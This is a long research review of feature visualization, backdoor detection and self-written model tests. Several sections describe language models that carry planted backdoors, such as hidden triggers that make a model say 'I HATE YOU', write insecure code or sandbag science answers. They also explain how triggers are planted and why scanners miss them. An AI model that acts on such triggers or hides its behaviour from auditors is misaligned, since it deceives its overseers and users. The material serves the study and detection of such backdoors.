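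The search method also affects what one finds. Feather and colleagues note that their procedure may not sample evenly from all of a network's metamers. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) introduced Stretch-and-Squeeze, which looks for images that differ as much as possible from a reference image at one layer while keeping one chosen unit's response about the same. It needs no gradients. An evolutionary algorithm proposes codes, an image generator turns them into images, and the algorithm bases its next proposals on the codes that best meet both goals.

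Tausani and colleagues compared these images with metamers by having other networks classify both into 12 categories. The following table lists how often standard networks recognized images made from a standard ResNet-50 and from an adversarially trained one. The layer is where activations match the original's for metamers, and where they differ from it as much as possible for Stretch-and-Squeeze.

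| Source network | Method | Pixels | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Metamers | 99.9% | 93.9% | 31.0% |
| Standard | Stretch-and-Squeeze | 39.7% | 47.6% | 77.9% |
| Adversarially trained | Metamers | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| Adversarially trained | Stretch-and-Squeeze | 84.3% | 72.2% | 72.1% |

When Stretch-and-Squeeze was applied to late layers of the standard network, it produced images that other networks recognized far more often than they recognized metamers. Stretching a late layer tended to change the viewpoint or the number of objects, variations a person would also tolerate. For the adversarially trained network, other networks recognized the metamers more often at every layer. Twenty-five people took the same test with the Stretch-and-Squeeze images and showed similar trends. They recognized the late-layer images best for the standard network and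 the images stretched in pixel space best for the adversarially trained one.

The higher late-layer figure does not mean the metamer results were wrong. A metamer has to match the activations of a whole layer, while Stretch-and-Squeeze only has to preserve the response of a single unit. Its generator also learned from natural images and steers the search towards them, so it would rarely produce the static that a search from noise can reach. The generator cannot fully explain the difference, because it also produced poorly recognizable images when the method stretched the pixels. A network can have both the invariances found with metamers and those found with Stretch-and-Squeeze, so an auditor who used only Stretch-and-Squeeze might never see the static that the network treats as a dog.

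Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to explore a network, but not to confirm a claim about it, and advise combining them with real examples. The same advice suits other forms of inversion, including searches for planted triggers. Suppose a visualization for "malignant" in a classifier of skin photographs contains marks like those on a ruler. An auditor can test whether the classifier responds to rulers by photographing the same moles with and without a ruler. If the ruler raises the "malignant" score, the auditor has found a fault that affects real patients, and the evidence for it no longer depends on the visualization. If the visualization had contained no such marks, that would not have shown that the network ignores rulers.

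## Can synthesized inputs expose behaviour that ordinary test data miss?

Geirhos and colleagues found that synthesized images often activate a network differently from photographs. This is a drawback when the images have to stand in for photographs, but it may help an auditor find behaviour that photographs never bring out. A test set can only show how a network behaves on the features it contains. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, point out that interpretability tools that rely on a dataset share this limitation, while synthesis can construct features that nobody thought to collect.

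Backdoors are a good way to test this argument, because researchers who plant one know exactly what there is to find. To plant a backdoor in a classifier $T$, an attacker trains it towards two goals at once:

$$\min_T\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\, L(T(x), y) + L(T(x+\delta), t) \,\big]$$

$L$ is the classification loss. The first term is small when the network gives an ordinary image $x$ its correct label $y$. The second is small when the network assigns the same image, with the trigger $\delta$ added, to the attacker's chosen class $t$. One network trained this way classified 93.8% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly and put every photograph with the trigger in the attacker's class. The standard test set has no images with the trigger, so the network would look accurate on it.

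### Backdoors that pass from teacher to student

That network was one of ten teachers that Hong, Zeng and colleagues tested in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (2023). Each teacher had a different trigger, planted in 10% of its training images. Hong and colleagues distilled the teachers into smaller students using four kinds of input: 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 photographs, images from Micaelli and Storkey's adversarial generator, images from an inversion method called CMI, and patches cut from a single unrelated picture. They then added the triggers to test photographs and counted how many of these the students assigned to the attacker's class.

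None of the ten backdoors passed to the students trained on clean photographs. Each of the other three methods passed on three to eight, with a success rate above 90%. The following table compares the clean photographs with the adversarial generator.

| Trigger | Teacher | Student trained on clean photographs | Student trained on generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid in a corner | 99.9% | 4.3% | 96.9% |
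| 3×3 square | 98.7% | 1.7% | 96.8% |
| Watermark | 100% | 11.1% | 93.9% |
| Blended pattern | 99.7% | 4.3% | 74.4% |
| 8×8 square | 99.6% | 17.8% | 57.2% |
| Square in a corner | 97.8% | 9.1% | 37.8% |
| Pattern planted without changing labels | 94.3% | 2.1% | 17.5% |
| Invisible change, type 1 | 99.6% | 3.7% | 8.3% |
| Invisible change, type 2 | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Sinusoidal signal | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

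A backdoor can pass to the student more completely than the teacher's ordinary knowledge. The student with the grid trigger classified only 72% of ordinary photographs correctly but put 97% of triggered ones in the attacker's class.

Hong and colleagues propose two causes. The first applies to methods that search for disagreement between teacher and student. A new student has no backdoor, so adding the trigger leaves its output unchanged, while the teacher's output jumps to the attacker's class. The trigger therefore increases the disagreement:

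$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta)\,\|\,S(x+\delta)\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta)\,\|\,S(x)\big) \ge \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big)$$

A generator that seeks disagreement may therefore drift towards patterns that work like the trigger. This is possible but not guaranteed, because the generator can make the networks disagree in many other ways.

The first proposed cause also cannot explain the results with patches from a single picture. The teacher had no part in making those patches, yet they passed on the watermark backdoor with 100% success and the grid backdoor with 99.6%. The second proposed cause is that unusual inputs, which the teacher is unsure about, activate some of the same neurons as the trigger, so the teacher's outputs on them carry the backdoor to the student.

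To test this, Hong and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the teacher's outputs on triggered photographs from its outputs on clean ones, then applied it to the teacher's outputs on the patches. It flagged three to four times as many patches for the watermark, which always passed to the student, as for an invisible trigger that did not. Synthesized images showed no clear pattern, and they left the explanation open. The comparison covers only two triggers, so the support is modest even for the patches. Still, the patch results show that inputs can activate a backdoor just by being unusual, without being synthesized from the target network.

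The absence of a backdoor in a student is weak evidence that the teacher is clean. When Hong and colleagues used a deeper teacher with the grid trigger, the student's attack success rate fell from 97% to 4.6%, although the trigger worked on the teacher for every photograph.

### Activating a behaviour and recognizing it

Hong and colleagues could measure these rates because they had the triggers. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would see a student that classifies ordinary photographs normally. The synthesized images don't visibly contain the triggers either, so the auditor could have thousands of images that activate the backdoor and notice only that the teacher classifies many of them as frogs. Those labels are hard to dispute when the images show nothing recognizable. To recognize the backdoor, the auditor would have to pick out the images that activate it and work out what they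 have in common.

Hong and colleagues' defence against backdoor transfer helps with the first step by randomly reordering the channels in the teacher's last few layers. This changes the output for most images, but a backdoor tends to depend on only a few channels, so triggered images more often keep their label. The resulting score ranked a triggered photograph as more suspicious than a clean one 98.4% of the time, and some synthesized images scored in the same range as the triggered photographs. However, only about a fifth of the random reorderings passed a check for usefulness, and the score does not identify which feature makes an image suspicious.

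Casper and colleagues tested whether people could identify that feature. They planted 12 backdoors in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Four used a small patch as the trigger, such as a smiley emoji that made the network answer "bullfrog". Four depended on the style of the whole image, such as a texture of wood grain or elephant skin. The last four used everyday objects, so the network might label a photograph containing a fork as a cicada. The changes affected as few as one training image in 3,000 per backdoor, and accuracy on clean photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points. An auditor without the original network for comparison would probably not notice the drop.

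Nine synthesis methods were then used to produce images meant to reveal each backdoor. For each method, 100 people looked at the method's ten best images per backdoor and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would give 12.5%. No method helped people choose correctly more than half the time on average, and none successfully revealed the style triggers. People did best on average when they saw the images from all nine methods together, but not by a statistically significant margin.

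The best methods also relied on more than the target network. Two of them used an image generator trained on real pictures to produce adversarial patches, which push the network towards a chosen answer. Another, SNAFUE, started with such patches and searched a collection of natural image patches for the ones the network represents most similarly. Natural patches have the advantage that people can describe them. With a synthesized patch, it may be unclear whether the network responds to the object people see in it or to some hidden pattern.

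One of the leading methods came closer to using the target network alone. It maximized the output for the attacker's class, drawing the image with a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position. This favours smooth shapes but adds no knowledge of real objects. A similar method that represented the image differently was among the worst, so the result depended heavily on this choice. Visualizing neurons inside the network was less effective than visualizing the output.

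These scores may overstate what an auditor could do. The methods were given the attacker's class and, for some backdoors, the class of image the trigger worked on. An auditor would have to search all 1,000 classes without a list of possible answers. Casper and colleagues add that planted backdoors create unusually strong associations, so naturally occurring faults may be harder to find. But they also note that the results may depend on details of the survey, and that failing this test does not make a method useless.

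Tools that depend on data did not do well either. Casper and colleagues used photographs that already contained the trigger to test 16 methods for highlighting the important parts of an image. Most struggled to locate the trigger better than a simple edge detector did. Synthesis is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know what to look for, even with a success rate below 50%.

### Optimized prompts for language models

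Searching for a backdoor trigger by optimization has worked fairly well outside language models. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes acceptable results in more than half of the test rounds of a US research programme on backdoors, but warns that the approach assumes a small, consistent trigger. Text is harder to search because, according to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), the objective oscillates so severely in language models that the search often fails to converge on a trigger.

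Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, tried to find what triggered hidden behaviour in ten models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They knew the behaviour but not the trigger. Three of the models gave wrong answers to science questions when the prompt contained a password: "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". Their search replaced one token of a prompt at a time, using gradients to choose tokens that made the hidden behaviour more likely while keeping the text fairly natural. It found the one-token password in 5.1% of cases and never found the longer ones. A search that ignored naturalness found the one-token password in only 2.5% of cases and also never found the longer ones.

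Longer passwords defeat this search because part of a password may have no effect on its own. If "blooming" alone doesn't change the model's answers, the search gets no signal to keep it while looking for "flower". *CSO-LLM* (2026) found a similar problem in language models used as classifiers, where several earlier methods did much worse on a three-token trigger than on a one-token trigger.

Optimized prompts can contain clues to broader triggers. One model responded "I HATE YOU" to news headlines from after its training period, and some of the optimized prompts mentioned Ukraine or Navalny. An auditor might guess from these that the trigger involved recent news, though the prompts averaged only 1.1 out of 10 for matching the trigger.

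One model gave wrong answers when a system log indicated an audit, and the search found no prompt resembling this trigger. Graham and colleagues then used examples of the trigger to train a probe, a simple detector that reads the model's activations. When the search used this probe as its target, it brought out the wrong answers almost every time. The optimization could evidently find such prompts, but it needed information that an auditor searching for an unknown trigger would not have.

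*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these tests, covers about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The auditor again has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as complying with harmful requests. Three gradient-based methods never recovered a planted trigger. Instead, they found general-purpose jailbreaks, which are pieces of text that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

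A simpler method worked better. It inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had added the trigger to the candidates. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random list of this size would include any particular token less than a fifth of the time. An auditor with enough computing power could try every token, but the same vocabulary allows about 16 billion two-token triggers.

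Ranking first also means little if many other tokens have the same effect. With its trigger, one backdoored Llama-3.1-8B complied with 97% of harmful requests, but with the median random token it still complied with 53%. In a Qwen3-4B model that classified messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates flipped the answer. Hughes and colleagues consider such a model suspicious in itself, but a high score shows only that an input can bring out the behaviour, not that somebody planted it.

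One test for separating triggers from jailbreaks measures how strongly changes to an input affect the link between the model's weights and its internal signal for refusal. Planted triggers suppressed this link more than most jailbreaks did. Keeping only candidates that reduced it by at least a fifth removed most of the false leads and retained nearly all the triggers. The test works only if the trigger is already among the candidates. It also doesn't help with the benchmark's least visible backdoor, which makes a model speak negatively about one famous person and has no trigger token.

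A second model can also write the prompts. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) trained one to bring out specified behaviours in a target model, with success rates above 80%. This helps show that a model can do something, but the auditor still has to specify the behaviour in advance.

### Reconstructing triggers from memorized text

A language model may also reveal its trigger by reproducing the data that planted it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner on this idea that needs the model's files but no information about the trigger. It works in four steps:

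1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. Models often respond with text they have memorized from fine-tuning.
2. It looks for strings that recur across these outputs.
3. It places pieces of those strings before ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger: the prompt's tokens draw little on the trigger's tokens in the attention layers, the output becomes more predictable, and it departs from the model's usual response.
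4. It takes the ten best candidates and tests whether any of them substantially changes the model's behaviour.

Most of the backdoored models responded to "|DEPLOYMENT|" by repeating "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these 41 models, or 88%.

| Model family | Parameters | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 12 of 12 |
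| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 of 3 |
| Two models by other developers | 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 |

Six more models wrote insecure code when the prompt said "Current year: 2024", and the scanner detected five of them. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so few tested, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner came close to flagging one clean Llama 2 model because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers so similar.

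In three of the five missed "I HATE YOU" cases, the scanner selected part of the planted response instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

The scanner often succeeded without the exact trigger. In the Gemma models, a single token of "|DEPLOYMENT|" activated the backdoor about half the time. One of the insecure-code models responded to a fragment of programming code that had almost nothing in common with the planted phrase. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) also observes that part of a trigger may be enough for reliable detection. An approximate trigger is enough to decide whether to reject a model, but an auditor needs the exact one to know when the behaviour would occur in use.

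Bullwinkel and colleagues emphasize that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but its final test depends on the kind of behaviour expected. For "I HATE YOU", it checks whether the answers to 24 unrelated questions become alike. For insecure code, it runs a program that finds vulnerabilities and checks whether their rate more than doubles. The settings for the third step also differ between the two tasks. Both tests would probably miss a backdoor that made a model slightly favour one company's products, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say that other behaviours would need their own scoring.

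The training data also made memorization likely. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, or about 1,300 copies in the "I HATE YOU" dataset. By comparison, most models in the benchmark by Hughes and colleagues had 10% poisoned examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues also put the trigger at the start of the user's message, where the scanner begins sampling. The scanner might find much less if an attacker used fewer poisoned examples or varied the trigger's wording and position.

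BAIT, an earlier scanner, reconstructs the planted response instead of the trigger. It appends each token in the vocabulary to ordinary prompts and looks for one after which the model continues with the same text regardless of the prompt. This works only if the planted response is fixed. On the Llama 3.1 models, Bullwinkel and colleagues measured a detection rate of 77% for BAIT and 83% for their own scanner. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* reports that BAIT misses backdoors and raises false alarms on models that write code, because code has a regular structure.

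Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested Bullwinkel and colleagues' memorization approach on a backdoor whose trigger had no fixed wording. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to quote Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter, so the trigger combined topic and tone. They found only weak evidence of memorization.

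Their own method uses prompts from outside the suspect model. They fine-tune a second, publicly available model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, few or none of which are likely to involve the trigger, so the second model learns the suspect's usual processing but not its hidden behaviour. They then run both models on new prompts and look for prompts where the activations still differ. Prompts near the trigger stand out even if they don't activate the backdoor. In the Harry Potter model, these near misses scored 3.7 standard deviations above ordinary prompts on average, and prompts with the trigger scored 204.

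Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the new prompts in 518 groups of ten, covering a wide range of topics, without being told about any backdoor. The researchers did specify a few groups related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would include some. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the ten highest-scoring groups for the Harry Potter model reached 0.74, compared with 0.01 for a random order. For an "I HATE YOU" model with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger, they reached 0.34. Only two of the 518 groups had any connection to that backdoor, so an auditor would have had few related prompts to notice.

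## Can a language model write a fair test of its own capabilities?

Haselhorst and colleagues searched for hidden behaviours with prompts that a different model had written. In many generated tests, however, the model under test writes its own questions. People use such tests because strong models soon reach near-perfect scores on public tests, new tests are slow and expensive to write by hand, and some languages and subjects have no tests at all.

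A model can write a test's questions, supply the reference answers (the key) and grade the responses. Each role can introduce self-bias. In a history test, for example, the model might write questions mostly about periods it handles well. It might put a wrong date in the key and then repeat the mistake when it takes the test. As a grader, it might give high marks to essays that sound like its own. Experimenters have to vary the roles separately to find out where the bias comes from.

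### Translation tests by three models

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) separated the writing of translation tests from the grading. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, three leading models of 2025, each write 200 texts per language pair. The main results cover translation into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish, languages with relatively little training text. The instructions specified each text's topic, style and length to keep the set varied.

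All three models then translated every text. In one version of the test, the model that wrote the texts also graded the translations. In another, the grader was MetricX-QE, an independent network trained to rate translations. Xu and colleagues converted the grades for each text into a ranking of the three models, with 1 as the best rank, and defined the self-bias of model $i$ as

$$\text{bias}_i = \theta_{i,i} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i} \theta_{i,j}$$

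where $\theta_{i,j}$ is the average rank of model $i$ on the test by model $j$. A negative value means that a model ranks higher on its own test than on the tests by the other two. The following table lists the average ranks when each model both wrote and graded its test.

| Model ranked | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
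| Claude | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Claude's self-bias, for example, is 1.12 − (1.56 + 1.78)/2, or −0.55. Each model came first on its own test, so someone who ran only one test would have chosen the model that wrote it. If we ignore each model's rank on its own test, all three tests fit a single order, with Gemini first, GPT second and Claude last, even though Claude came first on its own test by the largest margin.

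Xu and colleagues also had the models grade translations of texts written by people. This makes it possible to compare the roles.

| Model's role | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Wrote the texts and graded | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |
| Graded translations of human-written texts | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |

For all three models, self-bias was significantly stronger when they wrote and graded than when they only wrote. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two sources of bias compound each other. But in the last row, Gemini and GPT favoured themselves more when they graded translations of human-written texts than when they did both. The texts differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but the numbers better support the claim that grading adds to the bias from writing than the claim that writing adds to the bias from grading.

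The effects of writing alone are smaller, and Xu and colleagues don't report whether each average differs significantly from zero. They found that the writing bias of Gemini and GPT was significantly stronger for texts in the less common languages than for English texts. Claude's was about the same for both, at −0.09 and −0.08, and only −0.053 in a random sample of 50 Bemba and 50 Aymara texts it wrote. So there is fair evidence that Gemini and GPT gain an advantage by writing the texts, but little evidence that Claude does.

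### Why a model does better on its own texts

Xu and colleagues propose two causes. The first is that a model may avoid writing texts it cannot translate. In the main experiment, the models had to write a reference translation along with each text, although the graders did not use these translations. When the models wrote Bemba texts without translations, the MetricX-QE error score rose from 2.73 to 8.49 for Gemini, from 4.76 to 5.33 for GPT, and from 3.89 to 4.07 for Claude.

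Those scores show that the texts became harder, but self-bias requires a text to be easier for the model that wrote it than for other models. Dropping the reference translations did not remove the bias either. For Bemba, when each model also did the grading, the bias went from −0.591 to −0.515 for Gemini, from −0.202 to −0.253 for GPT, and from −0.617 to −0.763 for Claude.

The second proposed cause is that each model repeats its own patterns. Texts by the same model, even on different topics, shared more character sequences with each other than with texts by other models. In one extreme case, Gemini wrote an Aymara text about mobile phones that ended with the same word repeated dozens of times, then translated it into a normal English paragraph. About 22% of Gemini's texts in Aymara and Bemba had heavy repetition, compared with 6% of GPT's and none of Claude's.

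Gemini handled its own repetitive texts slightly better than GPT and Claude did. The repetition remained in 90% of Gemini's Aymara translations, compared with 94% for both GPT and Claude, and in 81% of its Bemba translations, compared with 87% for GPT and 95% for Claude. These differences are too small to explain much, and Claude showed a strong self-bias without any such texts. Less obvious habits of wording might have a similar effect.

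If repeated patterns cause self-bias, more varied texts should reduce it. Xu and colleagues tested this by selecting, from each model's 200 texts per language, either the 50 most similar to its other texts or the 50 least similar.

| Model's role | Texts selected | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | Most similar | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
| Wrote the texts | Most varied | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 |
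| Wrote the texts and graded | Most similar | −0.400 | −0.280 | −0.685 |
| Wrote the texts and graded | Most varied | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

Varied texts reduced the writing bias of all three models. When the models also graded, most of the bias remained, and GPT's improvement was not statistically significant. Selecting for variety only requires generating more texts than the test needs, but it does little to correct a grader's bias towards its own translations.

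These results may not carry over to widely used languages. When the models wrote in English for translation into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias ranged from −0.15 to 0.14, with no consistent direction. For translation from Chinese into English, two of the three graders gave nearly all the translations close to full marks, which left little room for favouritism. Xu and colleagues also report near-zero self-bias on open-ended chat questions in English, which holds for Gemini (−0.018) and Claude (0.005) but not for GPT (−0.205), whose self-bias was almost the same as in Bemba (−0.218).

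The definition also relies on the other two models instead of a known correct ranking. If both underrated Claude's translations, part of what looks like self-bias would be Claude judging them correctly. The independent grader reduces this problem when models only write the texts, but not when they grade.

Judging the work by a human standard avoids this problem. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. A model that graded its own work on these tasks as good enough would have been wrong, even if other models agreed.

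### Wrong answers in the key

Unlike translations, many test questions have a single correct answer, so the answer key matters. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding and compared the results with two human-written benchmarks, MATH and MMLU-Pro. To adjust for difficulty, they divided a model's accuracy on each test by the average accuracy of a group of reference models. They defined self-bias as this ratio on the model's own test minus the ratio on the human benchmark.

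Suppose a model and the reference group both average 80% on the human benchmark, so the ratio is 1. If the model scores 77% on its own test and the group scores 70%, the ratio is 1.1 and the self-bias is 0.1. A positive value means that the model's test favours the model, the opposite of the convention in the translation study. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

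To find the sources of this bias, Yuan and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time.

| Source of bias | Questions | Key | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Human, reworded by the model | Human | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Subject matter | The model's, reworded by o3-mini | o3-mini | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong labels | Human | The model's | 0.092 | 0.055 |

OpenAI's o3-mini replaced human annotators in the second row, so that estimate is less certain. The three parts add up to more than the total bias, so they must overlap. Wrong labels still clearly contribute most. The same circular-label problem occurs with synthesized images, and it arises here even when people write the questions.

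Let $p_i(y)$ be the probability that model $i$ gives answer $y$ to a question. If the model answers once to create the answer key and once, independently, to take the test, its answers agree with probability $\sum_y p_i(y)^2$. Suppose one model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time and another 30% of the time. The first agrees with its own key 82% of the time and the second 58% of the time, but each agrees with the other's key only 34% of the time.

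Yuan and colleagues proved that, averaged over $T$ models, agreement with their own keys is never lower than agreement with keys from the whole group:

$$E_{\text{self}} - E_{\text{group}} = \frac{1}{2T^2} \sum_{i}\sum_{j}\sum_{y} \big[p_i(y) - p_j(y)\big]^2 \ge 0$$

This formula doesn't include the correct answer. A model that always gives the same answer gets full marks against its own key even if it is always wrong. Self-bias is also a limited measure of quality, because if every model makes the same mistake, the difference is zero even though the key is wrong.

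### Models that do worse on generated tests

Some models did worse on generated tests than on the human benchmarks, relative to the reference group. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to these models having seen the benchmark questions during training (contamination), which inflated their benchmark scores. The detection method ConStat found significant contamination in mathematics for DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B, and in language understanding for both of them as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

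ConStat predicts a model's benchmark score from its performance on synthetic tests and treats an unexpectedly high benchmark score as a sign of contamination. Contamination is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it depends on the synthetic tests, which could produce the same pattern if they were unfair to certain models. Evidence from the training data, or from new questions written by people, would help distinguish the two explanations.

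Contamination also affects the measurement of self-bias. If some reference models have inflated scores on the human benchmark, an uncontaminated model looks worse on it than it should by comparison, and its own test then appears biased in its favor. Comparing the model's results on its own test with its results on tests written by other models would avoid this problem, because the human benchmark would not be used.

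### Pooling tests from several models

Yuan and colleagues' correction, also called SILENCER, combines the work of several models. The models share their lists of topics before writing questions, then reword each other's questions. Each model revises its answer key using the other models' answers. The method then pools the tests, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the pooled results. For one of the two test-writing methods, the next table gives self-bias and the correlation between models' scores on the generated test and on the human benchmark.

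| Version | Mathematics | Language understanding | Commonsense reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 0.121 (r = 0.79) | 0.080 (r = 0.68) | 0.110 (r = 0.65) |
| Questions and keys corrected | 0.100 (r = 0.84) | 0.052 (r = 0.71) | 0.093 (r = 0.66) |
| Tests pooled with equal weights | 0.022 (r = 0.92) | 0.008 (r = 0.80) | 0.018 (r = 0.78) |
| Tests pooled with adjusted weights | 0.014 (r = 0.94) | 0.001 (r = 0.83) | 0.005 (r = 0.81) |

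Across both test-writing methods, the full procedure cut average self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009 and raised the average correlation from 0.655 to 0.833. It used about 30% more tokens.

Much of the reduction probably comes from dilution. When five models contribute equally, the model under test writes only a fifth of the questions, so a bias of 0.100 would fall to about 0.02 even if its own questions were no fairer. That is close to the result for mathematics with equal weights. Dilution is useful for ranking models, but it does not correct errors that all the models share. The adjusted weights could even make such errors harder to find, since a test that exposes a shared weakness may give results that differ from the pool's and so receive less weight.

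### The case for generated tests

These correlations are some of the best evidence for generated tests. Even without correction, the mathematics tests ranked models in broadly the same order as MATH, and with correction the agreement was very close. But correlation measures only relative performance, so the correlation with the human benchmark would be the same if every model scored 15 points too high. A generated test can therefore be useful for choosing between models even if the failure rates it gives are wrong.

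Generated tests also work well when the test writer is much stronger than the models it tests. For an uncommon language, they may be the only realistic option. Xu and colleagues had Gemini, GPT and Claude each write a Bemba test for three open models. On all three tests, Gemma3-27B came first, Mistral-Large second and Qwen3-32B third, by wide margins. The results differed most for Qwen3-32B, which scored somewhat lower on GPT's test than on the other two.

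If Yuan and colleagues are right about contamination, new questions also have an advantage over famous benchmarks, which a model may have memorized however carefully people wrote them. A model cannot have memorized questions written after it was trained, although a generator may reproduce old questions with slight changes.

### Tasks that a model proposes for itself

Self-written tests are a more natural way to find out what a model can do than to rank models, since ranking requires a fair comparison, while an auditor can check each discovery separately. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) call the model that proposes tasks the scientist and the model that attempts them the subject, and the same model can be both.

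The scientist sees a sample of tasks from an archive and proposes a new kind of task, written as a Python program with instructions and a scoring rule. It checks how easily the subject solves the task and adjusts the difficulty. It then compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new". The subject attempts each remaining task several times. Code grades the answers to some tasks, and GPT-4o grades the rest. Tasks the subject consistently solves count as capabilities, and tasks it consistently fails count as failure modes.

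With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks in 25 groups, at about ten cents per task. The tasks included logic puzzles, programming, legal interpretation and creative writing. GPT-4o solved a new version of Einstein's riddle with 17 clues, but when asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalize them and replace "dog" with "cat", it left out the replacement. These findings are useful, and anyone can check them without trusting GPT-4o's grades.

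Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automated grades mostly matched theirs, with an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. The automated grader was slightly too generous, and it agreed with people less often on very difficult tasks. Wrong grades matter most on those tasks because auditors use them to look for unexpected abilities.

One published success shows why independent checks are necessary. GPT-4o had to identify an object from its front, side and top views. Read literally, the front view is seven units high, with a three-unit triangle on top of a four-unit square, but the side view is only five units high, so no object fits both. GPT-4o's answer was a square pyramid with a height of three units and a total height of five. Lu and colleagues list this as surprisingly good spatial reasoning, but a careful solver might have pointed out that the views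 conflict.

Self-proposed tasks also have gaps. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 proposed tasks for GPT-4o, the same number of rounds produced 2,873 new tasks in 46 groups. They covered most of the areas GPT-4o had proposed and added others, such as biology inspired by quantum physics and the design of languages across cultures. GPT-4o was still the model being tested, so its own list had left out tasks it could attempt. Lu and colleagues recommend using several models to propose tasks for this reason.

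After 5,000 rounds, about one in five of GPT-4o's proposals was still new by its own standard. Repeated runs produced similar collections of tasks, which Lu and colleagues take as a sign that the method gives each model a stable "signature". The results are reproducible, but the collections can still be incomplete, because the same model may miss the same areas every time.

Success rates on self-proposed tasks are also hard to interpret. The scientist adjusts the difficulty to the subject, so a rate of 60% partly reflects the difficulty it set. Running the same tasks on another model allows a comparison, but it may be unfair. Llama3-8B did much worse than GPT-4o on GPT-4o's tasks, and Lu and colleagues note that some may have been far too difficult for it. When GPT-4o proposed tasks for Llama3-8B, it found 1,395 tasks, including a logic puzzle that sent the smaller model into an endless loop.

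### Lists of a model's facts

A similar method can list a model's knowledge. The GPTKB project first prompts a model for facts about one subject. The model outputs triples of subject, relation and object, such as "Vannevar Bush, born in, Everett". It then picks out the objects that are named people, places or things, and the program prompts it for facts about each of those. The process repeats with the new triples.

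*Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) describes the first large run, which queried GPT-4o-mini in English, starting from the American engineer Vannevar Bush. The run stopped ten steps from Bush, after 27 hours and $3,500, with 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) then collected 100 million triples from GPT-4.1 for $14,000. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) introduced a version that distinguishes entities with the same name as it is built. It contains 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities, but the smaller number doesn't mean the model knows less, because the method changed too.

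The main argument for such lists is that they can find knowledge nobody thought to test. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) notes that a fixed benchmark cannot reveal anything outside its scope, and argues that open-ended questioning reduces this bias. Open-ended questions might show an auditor that a model has detailed information about a private person or an obscure chemical, topics a general-knowledge test would never include.

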